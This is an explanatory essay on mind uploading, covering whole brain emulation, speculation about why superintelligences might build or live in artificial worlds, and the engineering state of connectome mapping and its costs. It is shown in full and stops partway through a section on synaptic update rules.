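# Uploading human minds into artificial worlds, and whether uploads could compete with superintelligences

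## What the question is and the terms it needs

Mind uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer, using a program that models the person's brain closely enough to think, remember and act as that person would. Nobody has done it. One reason people give for wanting it is to live longer. Another is that they expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans, and think people will have to become programs themselves to have any part in what the machines do.

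In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines a future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. The minds running on it are mostly machines at least as clever as people, and they eventually become far cleverer. Each mind must buy the memory and computing cycles it needs with the products of its work. Some minds turn raw matter into more computer. Others solve physics problems, arrange deals for a commission, or run banks that store and lend computing space. A mind that earns too little shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture. A person copied from a human brain would enter this economy with a simulated body and a lifetime of human habits, and would also have to find something to sell in order to buy memory and cycles.

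### Superintelligences and their worlds

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests that it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and according to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, it might cope partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence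 can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be faster than they are.

Chalmers would not count speed superintelligence as superintelligence, because he treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent. On his view, making a mind faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how uploads are classified. An upload on a very fast computer could be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but a person of ordinary intelligence who thinks very fast by Chalmers's. A large, well-organised team of copies of the same person might also qualify as a collective superintelligence. It is harder to say whether uploads could reach quality superintelligence without changes to the mind itself.

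An artificial world is a computed environment that a mind can perceive and act in. It need not look like a place. Moravec gives the example of a chess program, whose world is chess itself, represented as a compact mathematical description of positions and moves, without wooden pieces or a staring opponent. A human mind would presumably want streets, weather and a body.

### Uploads and emulations

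An upload is a human mind running as a program copied from a particular person's brain. Writers have never agreed on the terms. Moravec calls the process "downloading", and the economist Robin Hanson later called the product an "em", short for emulation. The technical name is whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

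"Emulation" is a stronger word than "simulation". Describe a system by its state x at time t, by a rule f that takes the present state and the incoming signals I to the next state, and by a rule g that turns states into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the first only if it also has the same inner rule, f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A simulation can therefore use any method that gets the outputs right, unlike an emulation, which must follow the original's internal steps.

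Taken strictly, the definition probably excludes brains. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system two almost identical starting states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom accept a weaker standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Nobody could then distinguish the model's behaviour from something the original brain might have done.

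*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also ranks degrees of success. The activity of an "individual brain emulation" resembles that of the original brain more than any other brain's does, and the emulation keeps most of the original's memories and skills. The paper lists three further achievements but does not examine them: the emulation can fill the person's social role, it has the same kind of experiences as the person, and it is a continuation of the same person. It is not obvious that achieving any one of these would guarantee the others. The word "upload", used only to describe the program, leaves open whether it has achieved any of the three.

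The builders of an upload would not need to know how a brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port code without understanding how it works if they know the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is how small units such as synapses and cells change state as they interact with their neighbours. If the builders reproduce that behaviour accurately and connect the units as the brain does, the large-scale behaviour should follow. The makers of a synthetic AI, by contrast, design or train it without copying a brain.

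### What uploading is not

Moravec's essay leads up to uploading by describing telepresence and virtual reality, two technologies that are easy to confuse with it. Both can be illustrated with a hypothetical harness that controls everything its wearer senses and measures everything she does. In telepresence, the harness is connected to a distant humanoid robot, so the wearer sees through the robot's cameras, feels through its skin, and moves its arms by moving her own. In virtual reality, the harness is connected to a computer simulation of a body and its surroundings. The wearer could pass between the two, for instance by leaving a simulated station through a portal that connects her to a real robot somewhere else.

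Both have an extreme form, in which engineers connect the nerves directly to the electronics, discard the harness and most of the body, and keep only the brain alive. Even this person is not an upload, because living neurons still do all her thinking. They work at biological speed, they age, and nobody can copy them to another machine.

Uploading means replacing the brain itself with a program. In Moravec's version, electronic parts gradually replace failing brain tissue until none is left. Chalmers also describes methods that slice and scan a frozen brain, and methods not yet possible that would leave the original brain intact. Someone who wants to live among superintelligences could visit an artificial world through virtual reality and keep a biological brain, but Chalmers thinks that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological minds would probably mean giving up that brain altogether.

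A chatbot trained on someone's letters and recordings is even further from an upload, though it might sound more like the person than a crude emulation would. However, Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, proposed a portable computer that watches and listens to its owner for years, learns to anticipate every response, fools friends on the telephone, and takes over the owner's life at death. He counted this as one way to transfer a mind. Chalmers likewise lists "reconstructive" uploading, which works from records.

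Sandberg and Bostrom think recordings are unlikely to be enough. A brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, scattered over a matrix of 10^22 possible connections, while a lifetime's recording of what a person senses and does comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. If the connections were random, specifying which ones exist would take roughly 3 × 10^15 bits, more than ten times the recording. Writings hold far less, since ten million words of plain text come to about half a billion bits. This comparison is only suggestive, because brain wiring is not random and much of it may have little to do with who someone is. But a program built from records still has to fill the gaps, mostly with knowledge of people in general. A very good mimic of this kind is a simulation in the sense above, because nothing in how it is built gives it the brain's inner rule.

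### Speed-up and subjective time

Subjective time is time as the running mind experiences it. The speed-up is the number of seconds the mind experiences per second of physical time. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) uses a speed-up of 1,000x. In it, the new upload finds a control labelled "speed" on its computer and turns it from slow to fast. At 1,000x, a calendar day holds about two years and nine months of experience, and a biological friend who takes two seconds to answer seems to take 33 minutes. The 1992 essay has a much higher speed-up of about 32 million, or a subjective year in every second. The speed-up is zero when the program is not running, so a thousand years in storage would seem like no time at all.

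Hanson points out that to a sped-up upload, messages would seem to take longer, so the Earth would feel bigger, and ordinary computers would seem slower and be less worth using. Moravec notes that if everything inside and outside a mind speeds up equally, the mind at first notices nothing. So if an upload has competitors, what matters is how much it speeds up relative to them.

### Where the idea comes from

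Sandberg and Bostrom tentatively trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who suggested in 1929 that synthetic parts could replace brain cells one at a time without breaking the continuity of consciousness. In 1978 Moravec described a procedure in which a robot surgeon models about a hundred neurons at a time and lets the patient test each replacement with a button, until the whole brain has been replaced. In that essay and another from 1986, he presented uploading as an answer to the threat that machines will overtake us, but by 1992 he expected even an uploaded human to fare poorly among them. In a 1994 article, Hanson supposed that uploads would arrive before anyone could write a human-level AI, and so would compete with biological workers and with copies of one another. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, covered scanning,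 modelling and computing power but left economics and philosophy aside. Chalmers took up the philosophy in 2010, complaining that academics had mostly ignored the subject. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated brain emulation as one of several paths to superintelligence, alongside AI. Hanson returned to uploads in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

### The chain of questions

Before a human can live among superintelligences in an artificial world, somebody has to build one. Very intelligent machines may not want or need such worlds. Moravec thought that competition would push them towards a universe made of computation, and we need to check that argument before relying on it. Uploading a human would then require a scan, a model good enough to run, a computer to run it on, and a world that a human mind can bear to live in.

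Chalmers asks "will I survive?" and splits the question in two: would the upload be conscious, and would it be me? The answers can differ, since a molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same kind of experiences as the original and still be somebody else. A "no" to either question would matter enormously to a person deciding whether to upload, but much less to the economy that uploads would join, because a program that works as well as the person did can do the same paid work whether or not anyone has survived.

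The question is whether an upload could keep up with superintelligent machines. Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with such machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He finds isolation and inferiority unattractive, but only integration requires humans to keep up. That may take more than running the upload on a faster computer, which leaves its program unchanged. Improvements that change the program raise the question of what is left of the human if the upload does keep up. The upload Moravec described in 1978 replaces its own skills and memories with better ones, until most of what it remembers happened to other people.

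## Why superintelligences might build artificial worlds to live in

People who hope to upload usually want to escape ageing and death, but a superintelligence that is already a program would need another reason to live in an artificial world. Writers have proposed reasons based on economics, the speed of light and a conjecture about how civilisations develop. Their arguments support the claim that superintelligences will turn most of the matter they control into computers much better than the claim that those computers will contain worlds for minds to live in.

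### Competition for matter

In Moravec's argument, organisations of robots spread into space and at first grow by claiming unused matter. As unclaimed matter becomes scarce, they have to do more with the atoms they already own, and those that find finer uses for their atoms outgrow the rest. Moravec compares this to miniaturisation, which by 1992 had made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. He expects this process to continue until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe is part of some useful computation.

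Two years later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that neighbours eat the minds that fall behind and use their space, materials, energy and useful thoughts for other goals. In this scenario, a computed universe comes about even if nobody wants one, because minds that waste matter don't last.

Moravec also estimated how many minds such a universe could hold:

- A human brain fits in 10^15 bits.
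- A simulated body and its immediate surroundings take a thousand times more, which makes 10^18 bits per person.
- A city of a million people therefore takes 10^24 bits.
- The solar system has 10^56 atoms. If every 100 atoms store one bit, it holds 10^54 bits.
- Dividing 10^54 by 10^24 gives room for 10^30 cities.

One solar system could store a hundred million cities for each of the roughly 10^22 stars in the visible universe. Moravec multiplies that capacity by 10^11 stars in a galaxy and 10^11 galaxies to reach 10^51 cities, although his inputs give 10^52.

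Most of these inputs are guesses. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the brain's wiring, 3 × 10^15 bits if the connections were random, is higher than Moravec's figure for the whole brain. The factor of a thousand for a body and its surroundings has no derivation. The density of one bit per 100 atoms is more cautious. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the likely limit for molecular systems at around one bit per atom, and Moravec cites a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein that would allow about a megabyte in the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom. The number of atoms is roughly right (it is nearer 10^57), but almost all of them are in the Sun, and nobody knows how to build memory from the Sun's material.

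Most of this doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the builders could use only the Earth, which has about 10^50 atoms, they would have room for 10^24 cities, or a hundred for every star in the visible universe.

A more serious gap is that Moravec counts only storage. A stored mind experiences nothing unless it is running, and running it takes power, cooling and connections between its parts. A real system would also need matter to collect energy, sense its surroundings and defend itself. Competition gives an owner a reason to turn matter into computers only until the next kilogram would be more useful as something else. That point could come when computers make up 99% of the matter or only 10%, and Moravec gives no reason to expect one over the other.

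He also assumes that competition continues. If one agent, or one very well coordinated group, came to control everything within reach, no rival could punish it for waste, so it could leave Jupiter intact because it liked how the planet looked.

### The slowness of the physical world

Bostrom expects very fast minds to prefer working with digital objects, because software, unlike physical objects, can respond as quickly as they think. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, he imagines a mind running at 10,000x while a friend drops a teacup. The cup takes several hours to fall to the carpet, and the mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is a little too long, since a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, which is 75 minutes at 10,000x. At 1,000,000x, the mind could do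 a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Distance also becomes a problem. To a sped-up mind, a signal that takes t seconds to arrive seems to take t multiplied by the speed-up, and no engineering can make a signal travel faster than light.

| One-way signal at light speed | Physical time | At 1,000x | At 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
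| Halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.28 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Sun to the Earth | 8.3 minutes | 5.8 days | 16 years |
| Nearest other star to the Earth | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

Waiting for a reply doubles each figure. Optical fibre adds to the delay because, according to Sandberg, it typically carries signals at about 70% of light speed. At 1,000,000x, a message sent by fibre to the far side of the Earth would seem to take more than a day.

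*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes what life would be like for a mind running a million times faster than a human's. Light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jetliner. Minds could converse in real time only with others in the same building. Connections that carry gigabytes per second would feel like old modems, so a mind would have to keep a copy of most of the internet nearby to use it. The essay predicts that groups of fast minds would drift apart into separate cultures, much as human groups did when news travelled on foot. A commenter adds that financial trading computers already decide too quickly to coordinate usefully with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away.

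A fast mind would also have trouble sensing and moving physical things. Sandberg notes that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, because less light or sound arrives in each sampling interval. Moving things is harder still. Sending a command across a machine of length L at signal speed v and getting a response back takes at least 2L/v seconds. The machine's own reaction time adds to this, and for many large machines it grows with their size. If a robot arm took one second to pick up a cup, a mind running at 1,000,000x would wait more than eleven subjective days.

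This is a good reason for fast minds to do most of their talking and thinking with whatever is close by. It is a weaker reason to live in virtual worlds, because a fast mind could instead use very small bodies, which *Superintelligence 5* lists as the other way to cope. Small machines respond sooner, so a mind that controlled tiny robots could find the physical world less sluggish.

A fast mind doesn't have to be bored, either, because it could slow down or switch itself off until the cup landed. Several commenters on the LessWrong essay object that it gives machines human impatience. One argues that how much a mind cares about the future should depend on how long it expects to exist and how far ahead it can plan, not on how many thoughts it can fit into a day. That seems logically right to me, but it doesn't settle what a particular mind would actually be like.

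Fast minds would still depend on slow processes. *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for things that thinking does not accelerate. For example, even if a factory could replace a whole generation of computer chips in eight hours, which would be astonishingly fast, a mind running at 1,000,000x would experience a wait of more than 900 years. A mind that wants more memory or speed therefore has a strong interest in what happens outside its artificial world, even if it finds those events tedious.

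### Turning inward for good

The futurist John Smart goes further than Moravec or Bostrom, proposing in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that every sufficiently advanced civilisation ends up in what he calls "inner space". His definition, quoted in Messerly's *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"* (2016), is that civilisations move to ever denser, smaller and more efficient scales of space, time, energy and matter, and finally to something like a black hole. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart adds that the capacity for simulation grows along the way. He also mentions a speculation that civilisations inside these black-hole-like domains might be able to meet almost instantly and compare what they have learned.

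Smart bases this on an analogy with biology. Identical twins differ in many unpredictable details but pass through the same stages of growth. He thinks civilisations also share stages of development, and that the turn inward is one of them. A civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would, in his view, be a developmental failure. He expects such failures to be very rare (quoted in Mind Matters, *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale*, 2020). Astronomers might at most detect brief broadcasts, or subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies, from civilisations that had not yet matured.

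The hypothesis would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen many times, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. But this absence is weak evidence for Smart's hypothesis, since astronomers would also see no signs if there were no other civilisations. The analogy with twins is weak too. Twins develop alike because they carry the same genes, which natural selection has shaped over many generations. Civilisations have no obvious equivalent, and the only one we can study has not finished developing.

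Smart's argument also requires almost every agent to turn inward. Commenters on the LessWrong essay, which likewise concludes that the future lies inward, point out that a single expansionist agent would make all the inward-looking ones irrelevant by collecting the matter and energy they left behind. Replying that such agents are rare would not help Smart much if one of them can spread across a galaxy. Physics also limits how much information fits in a given volume, so a mind that kept growing would eventually have to gather more matter.

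### What it costs to erase a bit

Energy raises the same issue in a form that physicists can calculate. As Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, observes, physical law constrains intelligent beings whatever their motives or culture. One such constraint is the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure takes a bit that could be 0 or 1 and sets it to 0. This makes the memory more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics something else must become more disorderly by at least the same amount. The computer usually does this by releasing heat, and the colder the surroundings, the less heat it has to release.

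The minimum energy needed to erase information is tiny. At room temperature, erasing all 10^24 bits of one of Moravec's cities would take at least 2,900 joules, less than one food calorie. At 3 kelvin, roughly the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the minimum would be about 29 joules. A computer can do most of its work without erasing bits by computing reversibly. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs its steps backwards to restore its original state. But it still has to clear new memory and correct errors, and over billions of years the energy this takes adds up.

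*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues from the formula that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources early, go dormant, and do most of its computing in the far future. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. The universe is cooling, and in about 1.4 trillion years its background temperature will approach a minimum near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A joule would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it is now. Minds made of software could pause and experience the wait as an instant. However, the civilisation would have to hold its territory and stop its own members from using the resources early, which requires the kind of coordination that Moravec's free market lacks.

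Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the calculation goes wrong by assuming that the disorder from erased bits must go into the cosmic background. In today's universe it can go elsewhere. Hot stars and cold planets, for example, are out of equilibrium with each other, and an ideal engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power erasures until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits that a body of matter can erase in this way is

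N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is its present entropy, or disorder, and S_max is the most it could have with the same energy. The temperature of the background does not appear in the formula. A civilisation that uses this matter carefully can erase bits now without giving up any later bonus.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would be worthwhile once the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and run it down to equilibrium. Until then, they find that it has an incentive not to wait. The civilisation could use even inert matter to build a container, trap some background radiation inside, and run an engine between that cold radiation and its own warmer matter, without waiting for the universe to cool further. Their model is simplified, and they leave open whether waiting would be worthwhile even at that late stage in a realistic account of the expanding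 universe. Still, their objection to waiting now looks sound, because it rests on the ordinary thermodynamics from which the Landauer limit follows.

Despite their differences, both papers expect a civilisation that cares only about computation to start by expanding. A mind that spends all its time on inner life may still have excellent reasons to send machines to other stars. This fits Moravec's picture, in which the computed universe grows outwards, much better than Smart's, in which civilisations withdraw and leave most of their surroundings untouched.

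Bennett and colleagues also point out that none of their reasoning is specific to computation. A civilisation that wanted to rearrange galaxies as art would face the same incentives. We can use thermodynamics to work out how a mind should use its resources to run an artificial world, but not to establish that it would want one.

### Minds that need no world

Some superintelligences would have goals that no artificial world could satisfy. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. If its goal concerns real paperclips, simulated ones are worth nothing to it. The same is true of more appealing aims, such as protecting the Earth's wildlife or finding out what dark matter is. Superintelligences with these goals would build computers to help them plan their work in the physical world.

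Goals also affect how far a mind would spread. Sandberg and colleagues note that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant regions off from each other. A civilisation that valued shared knowledge would gain little from colonies it could never hear from again, whereas one that valued happy lives anywhere would gain just as much from lives it could not contact.

Even a mind that works entirely with information may not need a world in the everyday sense. Moravec describes the consciousness of his chess program as "pure chess", though he offers no evidence that it has any experience. The consciousness of a more capable program could likewise be pure mathematics or pure finance. Such a program would have a world in the broad sense, but a human visitor would find nothing in it to see or walk through.

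Moravec's storage figures give a reason to doubt that competition will produce inhabited cities. He estimates that a person takes 10^18 bits to store, of which the mind takes up only a thousandth and the body and surroundings take up the rest. The 10^54 bits he gives for the solar system could hold 10^36 people with their surroundings, or up to 10^39 minds of the same size without bodies or surroundings. If competition eliminates wasteful uses of matter, as Moravec's argument for a computed universe holds, simulated streets and weather seem like obvious candidates for elimination.

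Programs that trade with each other would still need something in common, such as ways to find one another, describe what they are selling and enforce agreements. In that sense they would share an environment, though it might resemble a stock exchange's computer system more than a place.

### Worlds as tools

Machines have a clear reason to build detailed simulated worlds, because mistakes made there do little harm. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, proposed giving robots a general world simulator in which they could try out actions before taking them. If a simulated robot fell down a simulated staircase, the real one would learn to avoid standing at the top of the stairs. In its idle time, it could replay the day's events with variations and prepare for problems it had not yet met. In his 1994 essay, Moravec expected robots with this ability between 2020 and 2030, and suggested running the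 simulation slightly faster than real time so that a robot could foresee trouble and change its plans.

AI developers now use simulated worlds in much this way. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into an environment that a person or an AI agent can move around in. The company presented it partly as a training ground for agents. The same year, Danijar Hafner and colleagues described Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings and practised inside that model. It then found diamonds in the actual game, which takes a long sequence of steps, without having practised there.

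These systems are good evidence that artificial worlds help machines learn, but they provide very little evidence about whether a machine would choose to live in one. People selected the worlds and the tasks, and judged Dreamer 4 by how well it did outside its own model. When practice in a simulation stops improving performance elsewhere, a developer has no reason to keep the simulation running.

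A very fast mind could still come to live in simulations it built as tools, in the sense of spending most of its time there. If each physical action takes a second, a mind running at 1,000,000 times human speed has about eleven subjective days to rehearse the next one. It might spend nearly all of that time in simulations and only rarely check what its machines were doing in the physical world. It would want the simulations to match the physical world wherever that affected its plans, but it could leave out everything else.

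Moravec suggests that a superintelligence might also build a world with people in it, by remembering them. A mind of the far future might occasionally think about human history, and if it were powerful enough, it could recall a person so completely that the person would be alive inside the memory. He argues that even if such minds gave us an infinitesimal share of their attention, they would replay our entire history many times, and he concludes that the present moment is almost certainly one of these replays. This conclusion assumes that superintelligences would take at least a slight interest in us and would remember us in far more detail than most purposes require. For instance, a mind that wanted to know why a war began could probably find out without simulating every detail of each soldier's life.

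## How a human brain would be copied into a computer

The only method of copying a human brain that is close to existing technology starts with a dead brain. Technicians would preserve it, slice it or make it swell, photograph it in enough detail to show every synapse, and trace the neurons through the pictures. They would then have to work out how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron and the rules by which it changes as the person learns. Researchers have done the earlier steps for several small animals, but nobody has done this last step for any animal.

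In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review progress on emulating the brains of the worm *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their review covers only the engineering, not whether an emulation would be conscious or keep a person's personality.

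### Preserving and imaging the tissue

Technicians first treat the brain with chemical fixatives, which lock its proteins in place before the tissue can decay. Fixation also permanently stops all neural activity, so they have to make any recordings of the working brain beforehand.

The images have to show details only tens of nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. Researchers who map nervous systems therefore want each point in the image to cover 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

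Electron microscopes are sharp enough, but electrons pass through only a very thin layer of tissue. A machine therefore cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and the microscope photographs each one. At 30 nanometres a slice, a human brain 93 millimetres tall would make about three million slices. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the pictures would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression Zanichelli and colleagues describe shrinks such images up to 128 times, which would still leave roughly 20 million terabytes. The pictures show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry.

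Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers form a gel throughout the sample, loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells, much like the absorbent material in a nappy, and carries the tissue's molecules apart with it. The sharpness that results is easy to calculate:

effective resolution = resolution of the microscope / expansion factor

If the tissue grows 16 times longer in each direction, a light microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can in principle resolve about 16 nanometres of the original. A method called LICONN, which uses roughly this much expansion, achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth in mouse cortex. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue, including the receptors that affect what a synapse does. But volume grows with the cube of the expansion factor, so a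 human brain expanded 16 times in each direction would fill nearly five cubic metres.

### Why a living brain can't be scanned this way

A brain can no longer function once it has been sliced or swollen. X-rays can image thicker pieces, but the demonstration that achieved synapse-level detail used frozen tissue in a resin that resists radiation damage.

Methods that leave the brain alive miss most of what an upload needs. Magnetic resonance imaging works through the skull, but each point in its images averages over a great many neurons. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Electrodes reach deeper but damage tissue on the way in, and surgeons using a high-density probe in patients' brains recorded only about 100 neurons at once.

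Chalmers's alternatives would need technology that doesn't exist. In his gradual version, tiny machines attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them, and then replace them while the person stays awake. His nondestructive version relies on future imaging that could record a living brain's full structure and activity. Moravec's robot surgeon would also be too slow. It replaces about a hundred neurons at a time, so at one minute per batch, replacing all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take more than 1,600 years. Working on every neuron at once would solve that, but it would require billions of machines small enough to fit among living cells and able to measure what each cell does. So anyone who uploads with a foreseeable version of today's technology will have to accept the destruction of their brain, whether or not they think that counts as survival.

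### From pictures to a wiring diagram

Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks where it meets others, producing a map of neurons and synapses called a connectome. An axon that runs 10 centimetres through the brain would cross about three million slices. If the software made one mistake per million slices, it would still make about three along that axon. Some mistakes split one neuron into several pieces, and others merge separate neurons, so people have to check and correct the results.

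Researchers spent 15 years producing the first connectome, of *C. elegans*, tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images. They finished in 1986 and had to combine sections from several worms, which would not work for copying an individual. The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, show how far the field had come by September 2025.

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
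|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | About ten complete connectomes | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain imaged several times, proofreading unfinished | About 80%, too slowly to catch single signals |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Complete female brain and male central nervous system | Single cells in part of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly not proofread | About 1 million |
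| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons proofread | About 100 per probe |

The human sample came from a patient's epilepsy surgery and makes up less than a millionth of a brain. Expert proofreaders spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. This estimate is probably too low, because a cubic millimetre of brain contains only part of most neurons.

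The cost of mapping connectomes has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

A mouse brain is the obvious one to practise on before a human's, and estimates of the cost and time needed have fallen sharply in a few years. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons that draws on his work as project lead of the 2025 review, starts from figures that the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, published in 2023. Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. It expected proofreading to add $7–21 billion, and the whole project to take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to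 finish in about five years for $100 million.

He credits three advances. Expansion microscopy allows imaging with light microscopes. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, has learned what real neurons look like. It rejects implausible joins between fragments and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The third advance is a labelling method from the nonprofit E11 Bio, in which viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain and each neuron makes its own combination of them. Software can then recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell, which made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in one test.

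Even with these advances, $100 million looks too low. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million for proofreading alone. A budget of $100 million also works out to about $1.40 for each of 70 million neurons, while Schons himself says that proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. Later in the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits his evidence better. Even that estimate depends on software soon doing almost all of the proofreading.

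The new methods would also have to scale up greatly to scan a whole brain. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is more than 40,000 times larger. An American project is trying to image up to 10 cubic millimetres with electron microscopes, but that is only 2–3% of a mouse brain. The protein labels would also be difficult to use in humans, because neurons must make the proteins while they are alive. A person would need gene therapy that reached neurons throughout the brain before the scan.

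### Why a connectome is not enough

Researchers can learn a lot about how a brain works from its connectome. For example, a model built from the fruit fly's wiring correctly predicts which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But researchers have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still cannot fully emulate its about 300 neurons.

One reason is that neurons also influence each other without synapses. Randi and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues review, switched on individual neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often travelled differently from what researchers would expect from the wiring. Much of the difference came from molecules that neurons release into their surroundings. The worm makes more than 300 kinds of small signalling proteins, and electron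 microscope images don't show which neurons respond to them.

Researchers also can't simply record a brain and adjust the model until its activity matches, because very different synapse settings can produce the same activity. A model may fit the recordings and still go wrong in unusual situations. Stimulating neurons one at a time distinguishes between these settings much better than recording alone. In a fruit fly, testing every pair of neurons would take about 20 billion experiments. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so testing just those would cut the number to about two million. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, which the worm experiment gives some reason to doubt.

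This is why Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that models of brains lack data more than anything else. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Its results suggested that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Schons likewise argues that worm and fly emulations have been held up by a lack of numbers to put into the model and never by slow computers, since 1980s hardware could already run a few thousand simple model neurons.

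The shortage of recordings will be worse for human brains, because nobody expects to record all the neurons in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. The alternative is to learn, in small animals, how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, and then use that knowledge to fill in what human recordings leave out. This would suit uploading well, because the neurons in a dead brain still have their shape and molecules. But nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure alone.

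### Update rules and frozen emulations

An emulation must also change in the way a brain does. Earlier, a single rule f took a system from one state to the next. For a brain, it helps to split that rule in two:

v(t+1) = F(I, v(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = H(v(t), w(t), m(t))

Here v is the fast electrical activity of the neurons, and w is the pattern and strength of the synapses. I stands for incoming signals, and m for the chemical conditions in the brain, such as hormone levels. F describes how neurons respond to one another from moment to moment. H contains the rules by which experience strengthens or weakens synapses over minutes and hours, and adds or removes them over days and weeks. A perfect scan would give w at the moment the technicians preserved the brain, but it wouldn't reveal H.

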